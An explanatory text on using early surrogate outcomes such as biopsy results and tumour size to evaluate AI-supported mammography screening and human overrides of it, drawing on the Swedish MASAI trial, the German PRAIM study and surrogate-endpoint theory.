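# Early surrogate outcomes for judging automated decisions

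## What a surrogate outcome is and when it can replace the final one

A surrogate outcome, or surrogate, is an early measurement that evaluators use in place of the final outcome, which is the later event that the decision-maker wanted to prevent or predict. Cancer researchers use tumour size in place of death, lenders use missed first payments in place of default, and probation agencies use broken rules of supervision in place of new crimes. Statisticians worked out most of the theory for drug trials, where waiting for deaths is slow and expensive. The theory applies equally to decisions that an algorithm makes and a person then reviews, where it can also take years to learn whether the algorithm was right and whether the reviewer improved on it.

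### One recalled mammogram

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve sites could choose to work with software that tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software. It tagged 154,891 of their mammograms as normal. Radiologists nevertheless sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women. Of those, 82 had a biopsy and 20 turned out to have cancer.

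Recalling a woman whose mammogram the software has cleared is an override, meaning that the human reviewer changes what the algorithm decided or recommended. (The count of 1,905 is a little generous. For many women only one of the two radiologists used the software, so some recalls may have come from a reader who never saw the tag.)

Suppose one of the 20 women wants to know whether the override helped her. Her biopsy result shows within weeks that she has a cancer the software missed, but not whether that cancer would ever have harmed her. Some cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without noticing them. Detecting a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death is called overdiagnosis. For an overdiagnosed woman, the override led to treatment that didn't benefit her.

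The next round of screening comes due after about two years. By then, some women who were not recalled will have found a lump or developed other symptoms and been diagnosed with cancer. Doctors use the term interval cancers for those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and kill more often, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, which is why screening programmes treat their number as a key measure of quality. Screens in Britain are three years apart, so a British evaluation of Google's mammography system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used 39 months of follow-up. That was long enough to show that the system picked up a quarter of the interval cancers.

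Deaths are the lastoutcome of screening to become known. The meta-analysis *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* pooled randomised trials and found that it took an average of 10.7 years to prevent one breast cancer death per 1,000 women screened, with a range of 4.4 to 21.6 years. Fifteen years is therefore a realistic time to wait before judging decisions by deaths. Even then, the judgement applies only to groups, because a woman who is alive fifteen years after her recall may have been saved by it or may never have been in danger. Measuring the effect on a whole group takes very large trials. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites an American mammography trial that followed 62,000 women for 18 years and a lung screening trial that followed more than 50,000 people for over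 7 years.

Waits in lending and criminal justice are usually shorter but still long enough to be a problem. A borrower can default on a five-year car loan at any point in its term, and on a mortgage decades after the lender approved it. Researchers who study reoffending commonly count new arrests or convictions over two or three years after release, sometimes longer, and the courts add further delay. In all these fields, the developer will probably have replaced the algorithm before anyone knows the final outcomes of its decisions.

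### Outcomes that the decision itself removes

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender that declines an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not learn what the defendant would have done if released. A screening programme that does not recall a woman gets no biopsy result for her. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a fair sample.

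How much of the missing outcome can be recovered later depends on the setting. A missed cancer is often found between screenings or at the next one, so waiting recovers part of what a biopsy would have shown. A declined borrower may get a loan elsewhere, and a credit bureau may then have a record of repayment, though for a loan on different terms. When a defendant is jailed, no later record can show what he would have done if released.

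The gap is lopsided, which matters most for judging reviewers. The German software also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists to look again when they judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues counted 2,233 such alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and no one examined those women further unless the second reader had raised a suspicion. So a radiologist who recalls a woman against the software's advice soon learns the result from a biopsy or a clear scan, while one who wrongly dismisses an alert doesn't find out for months or years. An evaluator who counts only biopsies will therefore record the reviewers' catches but leave out many of their misses.

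The same thing happens with loan approvals. If a loan officer approves an applicant against the model's advice, the lender can see whether the borrower repays. But if the officer rejects someone the model would have approved, the lender can't observe whether that person would have repaid.

Treatment also removes evidence. Once surgeons have taken out a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have killed the patient. Researchers therefore cannot identify overdiagnosis in an individual woman, so they have to estimate it by comparing how many cancers are found over many years in groups that had screening and groups that did not.

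### Prentice's criterion

In the 1980s, the usual standard for trusting a surrogate was a plausible biological link to the final outcome and a strong correlation with it. The biostatistician Ross Prentice thought this standard too weak. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he proposed calling a measurement a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the final outcome.

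To make this usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on data. Once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the intervention must add nothing to the prediction of the final outcome. Write Y for the final outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the intervention:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), or equivalently Y ⊥ Z | S

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the upright bar means "given". Prentice's own version concerns death rates over time. The compact form is closer to the one in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), which also conditions on what is known about each person beforehand. A second, easier requirement is that the surrogate carry some information about the final outcome.

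An example shows why a surrogate that meets the criterion can replace the final outcome. Suppose the surrogate is an advanced cancer diagnosis, which a share p of a group receives. If the risk of death is a for people with the diagnosis and b for those without it, the group's death rate is b + (a − b)p. If a and b are the same with and without the intervention, as the criterion requires, the intervention can change the death rate only by changing p. With a at 50% and b at 1%, an intervention that lowers p from 10% to 8% must lower the death rate from 5.9% to 4.9%. Researchers can therefore calculate this reduction from the diagnoses before the deaths occur.

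For a reviewed decision, the intervention Z can be the review itself, with Z equal to 1 when a radiologist checks the software's verdict and 0 when no radiologist does. The criterion then requires that women with the same biopsy result face the same risk of death whether or not a radiologist reviewed their mammograms. It would fail if, for instance, the extra cancers found through review were mostly slow-growing.

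Prentice's main example, from breast screening, shows how hard the condition is to meet. The proposed surrogate was advanced breast cancer, defined for instance as a tumour of at least 2 centimetres with some spread to the lymph nodes. Screening must make no difference to the risk of dying of breast cancer, both among women without an advanced diagnosis and among women with one. To meet the requirement for women without one, the definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough to include nearly every tumour that might kill. But a wide definition also includes tumours that screening catches at a more curable point, so screening could lower the risk of death among women with an advanced diagnosis. There may be no definition that meets both requirements.

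Later work has identified more ways screening can affect survival without changing the stage at which doctors find a cancer. Johnsen, Zhao and Zheng, in *Projecting surrogate value in the design of cancer screening trials*, name tumour size, cancer subtype, and whether screening or symptoms led to the diagnosis. They also object that many simulation studies build their conclusion into the model by assuming that screening affects deaths only through stage.

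A surrogate is also specific to a particular kind of intervention. Prentice argued that blood pressure may serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that biopsy results are a good guide when a programme adds a second radiologist does not automatically apply when a programme adds software. The same blood pressure reading can also mean a different risk in treated and untreated people, because a treated person may have had high blood pressure for twenty years before it fell to normal. Prentice ended up "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole concept of surrogates.

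Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion is not straightforward to verify and that it matches Prentice's definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes. Athey and colleagues point out that the criterion cannot be tested if one dataset records the intervention and the surrogate, and another records the surrogate and the final outcome. People who need a surrogate are normally in this situation. Athey and colleagues propose combining several early outcomes into one prediction, called a surrogate index, in the hope that together they capture what any single one would miss.

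### Two kinds of association

Because the criterion is so demanding, most researchers validating a surrogate look only for a strong association between it and the final outcome. There are two such associations, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the final outcome from person to person. Trial-level association is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome, across trials. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for evidence of both. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* explains that agencies deciding which treatments a health system will pay for give the most weight to trial-level evidence and rank individual-level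 evidence one step lower.

Three hypothetical trials each compare 1,000 screened women with 1,000 unscreened women, and the three control groups have the same outcomes.

| Group of 1,000 women | Advanced cancers | Deaths among women with advanced cancer | Deaths among all other women | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, each trial | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 60 |
| Screened group, trial A | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 60 |
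| Screened group, trial B | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 of 940 (3.2%) | 60 |
| Screened group, trial C | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 of 960 (4.2%) | 60 |

In every group, a woman with an advanced cancer is at least twelve times as likely to die as a woman without one, so the individual-level association is very strong. Yet the trial-level association is zero, because screening cuts advanced cancers by 20%, 40% and 60% in the three trials and prevents no deaths in any of them. Screening found some deadly cancers earlier, but the women died of them anyway. Their deaths are now counted among "all other women", and the resulting rise in that group's death rate violates Prentice's criterion.

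Long and colleagues describe a concern that blood tests for cancer detect some substances that come only from aggressive tumours, which may stay deadly however early doctors find them. Such a test could lower late-stage incidence (the rate at which cancers are diagnosed at stage III or IV in everyone invited or randomised) without reducing deaths.

Trial-level association is also hard to measure, because individual-level association can be mistaken for it. The obvious method is to plot each trial's estimated effect on deaths against its estimated effect on the surrogate and fit a line. Long and colleagues tried this on simulated sets of ten screening trials, with 20,000 people in each arm, in which screening had no effect. The association was significant by the standard test in 94% of the runs. People with late-stage cancer die more often, so an arm that has more late-stage cancers by chance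 will tend to have more deaths too. In simulations where the true effects varied between trials, false positives fell to 17% with 20,000 people per arm and almost to the expected rate with 100,000, which is more than most real trials can enroll.

### The surrogate paradox

In the table, the surrogate indicated a benefit that did not occur. A surrogate can also indicate the opposite of the true effect. Baker and Kramer showed in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) that this can happen even when the surrogate and the final outcome are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial. Perfect correlation puts each group's data on a straight line, but the two groups may have different lines. If the treated group's line is steeper, that group can have a lower average on the surrogate and still have a higher rate of the disease. Prentice's criterion amounts to requiring that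 the two lines coincide.

A surrogate paradox occurs when an intervention improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better final outcome, but the intervention makes the final outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007).

The standard historical case of a surrogate failing is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which more patients died on drugs that improved the surrogate than on placebo. The surrogate was extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Many patients have these after a heart attack, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so they were expected to prevent deaths too. The investigators randomised patients to a drug or placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their extra beats. After ten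 months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. That is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits VanderWeele with showing in 2013 that a treatment can raise the surrogate and lower the final outcome even when the two are positively associated. This paradox can arise in three ways.

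An intervention can affect the final outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate. A heart drug may reduce the extra beats while making a fatal rhythm more likely, and if the second effect is larger, more patients die even though their readings improve. This is a natural explanation of the trial's result, though its investigators wrote that the mechanism behind the deaths was still unknown.

Confounding, where something else causes both the surrogate and the final outcome, is another route. Extra heartbeats may be mainly a sign of scarred heart muscle, which is the actual cause of death. Suppressing the beats then leaves the danger unchanged. Similarly, borrowers with steady jobs make their first payments on time and also tend to repay in full. A lender that collects the first payments by automatic debit will see fewer early defaults without making borrowers' jobs any steadier. In both examples,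 the intervention merely fails to improve the final outcome, as in the table. Confounding produces the paradox itself when it is strong enough to make a harmful change in the surrogate look beneficial.

A surrogate can also mislead when a change improves detection for some people and worsens it for others. Imagine that a new way of reviewing mammograms finds 30 additional slow-growing cancers that would never have killed, but misses 5 fast-growing ones that the old way would have caught in time. The number of cancers found rises by 25, and more women die. The new method affects deaths only through detection, but the total hides that the gains went to women for whom detection made no difference, while the 5 women who needed it lost it. Overdiagnosis makes this a real risk wherever evaluators judge reviewers by the number of cancers they find.

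Weaker conditions than Prentice's can also rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together suffice when higher values of both the surrogate and the final outcome are better. First, people with higher values of the surrogate must do at least as well on the final outcome as people with lower values. Second, the intervention must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, since a rise in the average alone could hide losses. Third, at any given value of the surrogate, people who received the intervention must do at least as well on the final outcome as people who did not. The third condition is a one-sided version of Prentice's criterion, which requires the two groups to do equally well. The one-sided version is enough if the evaluator only needs to know that an intervention does no harm.

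This is the condition that failed in the heart trial, where patients with well-suppressed beats died more often if they were still taking the drug. Checking it means comparing the final outcomes of people with the same surrogate value, which requires a study that has waited for those outcomes. An evaluator who cannot wait has to rely on an earlier study, but Baker and Kramer warn that even a surrogate with a good record for one class of drug is hazardous to use for another.

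## Biopsy results: AI-supported mammography in Sweden and Germany

A biopsy usually provides the first firm evidence of whether a screening programme was right to recall a woman, so studies of mammography software start by counting the cancers that biopsies confirm. A Swedish trial also recorded interval cancers over the following two years, so researchers can check the early count against a later outcome. American researchers had already done the same check, more slowly, on an older kind of software.

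### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved it in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of American mammograms. The case for it rested largely on counts of cancers found and on reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of old mammograms with and without the software.

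*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is a typical reader study. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of which came from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. They also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% instead of 16.9%. That may look like a fair trade when a quarter of the cases are cancers, but in ordinary screening only about 6 women in 1,000 have one. If CAD shifted decisions by the same amounts there, screening 1,000 women would turn up 0.6 more cancers and cause about 70 more false alarms. (Interval cancers are unusually hard to see, so the real exchange could have been better or worse.)

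Randomised evidence also looked encouraging. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one radiologist using CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists.

The results from routine practice were worse. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities and the cancers diagnosed within a year of each screen. Seven facilities adopted CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician reported that their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

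A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, again found that recalls rose after facilities adopted CAD, while sensitivity (the share of all cancers that screening catches) did not change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reported no difference in sensitivity or specificity. The only gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. The comparison covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and CAD improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve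 breast cancer screening* (2015).

None of these comparisons was randomised, and facilities that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't. But Fenton and colleagues compared the same facilities before and after they adopted it, and the later studies had results in the same direction. CAD had been on the market for 17 years when Lehman and colleagues published their study.

### The Swedish trial

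The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software trained on more than 200,000 examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

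Radiologists in the AI group saw the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas. The investigators instructed them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a radiologist always made the final decision. MASAI therefore compared two ways of organising human review. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so we cannot tell from its results how much the radiologists added to the software.

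Only one radiologist read the mammograms of most women in the AI group, so the investigators first checked that the new procedure was safe. They were prepared to stop the trial if it found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. In 2023, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported results for the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). They also did 44.3% fewer readings with AI, which Lång and colleagues estimated saved about 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The size of this saving was partly a choice because, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out, whoever sets the threshold for a second reading determines how much work the software saves.

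The early cancer count raised some concern because 22 of the 41 additional cancers in the AI group were in situ, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous. Lång and colleagues noted that in the study by Fenton and colleagues, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after facilities adopted CAD, with no matching rise in invasive cancers, though the 34% increase could have been due to chance.

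*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later gave results for all the women, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers. The table combines results from the two papers, with the interval cancer counts taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

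| Outcome | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

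With all the women included, 23 of the 76 additional cancers (30%) were in situ. An evaluator who had stopped at the 2023 count would have put the share at over half. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software better as the trial went on. Chance could also explain the change, since the counts are small.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, so the types of cancer matter. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive, in the AI group and 6 in the standard group. Among the additional ductal carcinomas in situ, 12 were high-grade, 9 intermediate and none low-grade. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI helps to find "clinically relevant" cancer early. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive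 cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly, and this leaves more room for overdiagnosis than their conclusion suggests. Detection also did not rise for every type. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, though this difference could easily be chance. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers.

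### Did the early gain predict fewer interval cancers?

The investigators chose the rate of interval cancers as the trial's main outcome from the start. They set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, which the investigators would accept in return for saving radiologists' time.

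The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This was narrowly within the trial's limit of 20% more, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. With a p-value of 0.41, a difference at least this large would be common even if AI had no effect. Some coverage missed this point. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) described "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

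Biopsy results from the screening round therefore matched the later effect in direction but were a poor guide to its size. If every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, finding 76 more should have cut interval cancers from 93 to about 17, but there were 82. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, about one for every seven additional cancers found at screening, and even that difference may be due to chance. MASAI is also a single trial, so it cannot establish a trial-level association.

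Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of women with cancer at the outset. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Apart from chance, the difference of 65 has two possible explanations. Some women in the standard group may have cancers that doctors will find at the next screen or later, and some cancers in the AI group may be overdiagnosed. The two-year results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

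The same problem affects the trial's most favourable result. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%), with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. They calculate sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. An overdiagnosed cancer found at screening raises this figure as much as a deadly one. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would have caused harm.

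The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the standard group (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes with a worse outlook than luminal A, the most favourable one (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. Even the largest difference, in the subtypes, would arise by chance roughly one time in nine if AI had no effect. The three comparisons also overlap heavily, because a large, aggressive cancer counts in each.

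MASAI followed women after only one round of screening. The radiologists Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis told Hall that it is unclear whether the benefits will last into later rounds. The effect on deaths is also unknown, and *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* found no direct evidence that AI-supported screening improves survival. Longer follow-up may not show whether it does, because many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI, according to Lund University. If women from both groups now get the same AI-supported screening, any later difference in deaths can come only from the one round in which their screening differed.

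### The German study

PRAIM, the German study of software that tags mammograms as normal, covered four times as many women as MASAI but was not randomized. Its 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the software or their usual viewer. The comparison group was the women for whom neither of the two radiologists reading the mammogram used the software.

Some radiologists used that freedom in a way the investigators had not expected. Their worklists showed which mammograms the software had tagged as normal. They read those with the AI software, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining difficult cases. This put more of the suspicious mammograms into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by weighting the data according to which pair of radiologists read each mammogram and whether the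 software had tagged it as normal.

The correction raised the estimated gain in cancer detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Before it, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group. After it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. The AI group had more recalls than the comparison group before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) and slightly fewer after it (37.4 against 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on a placebo intervention, where the true effect was zero, and it gave a difference of only 0.8%. That is reassuring, but more than half of the detection gain still depends on the correction, which the Swedish result does not need.

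Judged by biopsy yield alone, the software helped. After the correction, 64.5% of biopsies in the AI group found cancer, compared with 59.2% in the comparison group.

The types of cancer detected in Germany are less reassuring than in Sweden. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. Among invasive cancers, detection of grade 1 rose by 30% and detection of grade 3, the most aggressive, fell by 29%, though both changes were only just statistically significant. The fall is unlikely to be a benefit of earlier AI-supported screens catching aggressive cancers sooner, because the software had only just been introduced and few women can have had such a screen. It may be due to chance or a flaw in the correction, or radiologists using AI may have missed some dangerous cancers. Interval cancer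 rates would help to distinguish these explanations, and Eisemann and colleagues leave them to an analysis after two to three years of follow-up.

### Errors caught in each direction

PRAIM recorded what the software advised and what the radiologists did, so we can count some of the errors each caught. When the "safety net" alerted radiologists to a mammogram they had judged normal, they changed their assessment 48% of the time. The table compares these alerts with the mammograms that the software tagged as normal but radiologists investigated anyway.

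| | Software questioned a radiologist's "unsuspicious" | Radiologists questioned the software's "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in question | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers confirmed | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

On these figures, the software caught ten times as many of the radiologists' errors as the radiologists caught of the software's, and with far fewer recalls. This comparison is rough, because an alert appeared after one radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and the other might have found the cancer anyway, although Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". Some of the cancers may also be overdiagnosed, since 61 of the 204 were in situ. The 204 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of harmful misses that the alerts prevented in these women.

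Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms that the software tagged as normal, which may understate how many they can catch. In the comparison group, the software also rated every mammogram, but the radiologists' viewer did not display the ratings. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the software rated as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those for which the software gave no verdict. However, the counts are small and radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software, so the difference is a reason to investigate but does not establish that the tag made them less careful.

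Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The gain in detection over standard screening would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15.0% instead of 2.5%. By this measure, having radiologists read those mammograms finds few additional cancers and causes many false alarms. But the calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found. It leaves out any they would have found if the tag had not influenced them, and those that both they and the software missed.

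The table omits several other errors. Some alerts that radiologists rejected may have been right. In another 536 cases, a radiologist accepted the alert but no recall followed. If the software and both radiologists missed a cancer on a mammogram, there was no disagreement to draw attention to it.

### Limits of biopsy as a surrogate

The errors are all missing because only recalled women have biopsies. MASAI has the same gap, even for the mammograms its software rated riskiest. Among the first 80,000 women, the software placed 490 mammograms in the top 1% of risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. The radiologists decided against recalling the other 301, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Most of those decisions may have been right, but there were no biopsies to confirm it at the time.

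One way to close the gap is to examine some of the women whom radiologists have cleared. The Swedish trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. It randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no scan. MRI can find cancers that would otherwise go undetected until symptoms appear or the next screen. It can also find harmless ones, so the trial's main outcome is advanced cancer over 27 months.

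A biopsy diagnosis depends on which pathologist reads it. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 cases each and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists agreed with the experts 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, 87% for harmless tissue without abnormal cells, and only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that do not amount to cancer. When the experts diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ, the pathologists gave a less serious diagnosis in 13% of readings and a more serious one in 3%.

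The study by Elmore and colleagues probably overstates how much pathologists disagree in everyday practice, because it deliberately included many difficult cases and gave each pathologist a single slide and no chance to consult a colleague. If pathologists judge both groups in a trial by the same standards, their errors will also partly cancel out when the groups are compared. But new software may find more of the borderline cases on which pathologists disagree. Lång and colleagues note that AI may be oversensitive to calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that are a typical sign of in situ cancer. If the software does find more borderline cases, part of a gain in detection would depend on where pathologists draw the line between atypia and cancer.

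In situ cancers raise a further problem even when every pathologist agrees on the diagnosis, because some will never become invasive. Grade is a rough guide to which ones matter. High-grade in situ cancer is likely to become invasive, as Hernström and colleagues explain, while low-grade in situ cancer may never harm the woman. A count of biopsy-proven cancers gives them all equal weight. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were in situ, so the software's benefit depends heavily on how many of them would have progressed.

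Later screening rounds can help answer that question. A more sensitive method may find many in situ cancers when a programme first uses it, because it picks up ones that have built up over several years. Lång and colleagues point out that the excess should shrink in later rounds. If it persists and invasive cancers do not become less common, most of the additional in situ cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

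## Tumour size: predicting deaths in breast screening

Pathologists measure the tumours that surgeons remove, so evaluators can weight each cancer by how often similar cancers kill. In *Trial Design Based on Surrogate End Points*, Day and Duffy (1996) turned this weighting into a method for predicting deaths and applied it to a British trial of how often to screen.

### From tumours to predicted deaths

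The evaluator sorts the cancers in each arm of a trial by size, by whether they have spread to the lymph nodes, and by grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. Earlier studies supply a fatality rate for each group, meaning the share of patients who die of the cancer within, say, ten years. If n is the number of cancers in a group and f its fatality rate, then

predicted deaths = n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + …

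Researchers usually combine the three measurements into one score, such as the Nottingham Prognostic Index. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* (Moss, Waller and colleagues, 2005) gives the index as 0.2 times the tumour's size in centimetres, plus its grade (1 to 3), plus a score for the lymph nodes (1 to 3). A 1.5-centimetre tumour of grade 2 that has not spread scores 0.3 + 2 + 1 = 3.3. That puts it in a group with a ten-year survival of 90%, compared with 98% in the best group and 47% in the worst.

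The numbers in this example are invented, with 10,000 women in each arm.

| Outlook | Fatality | Cancers, three-yearly screening | Predicted deaths | Cancers, yearly screening | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 60 | 3 | 80 | 4 |
| Middling | 20% | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Poor | 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | | 150 | 33 | 160 | 29 |

The predicted mortality ratio is 29/33, or 0.88, so yearly screening should prevent about one breast cancer death in eight.

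Day and Duffy calculated that their trial would get a result ten years sooner this way than by waiting for deaths, and that the variance of the estimate would be a third as large. The prediction is more precise than a count of deaths because chance affects the count twice, first in how many women develop each kind of cancer and then in which of them die. The prediction removes the second source of chance by treating the fatality rates as known. In the invented example, this cuts the variance of the log mortality ratio by a factor of 2.9.

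*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* (Begg and Leung, 2000) describes the argument for this extra precision as resting on Prentice's criterion and on survival data from earlier studies. If women with the same kind of tumour die at different rates in the two arms, the prediction will be wrong, however precise. Day and Duffy themselves thought surrogates hazardous, or even unacceptable, for questions of primary importance, such as whether mammography saves lives. They recommended them for subsidiary questions, such as how often to offer mammography.

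### Yearly against three-yearly mammography

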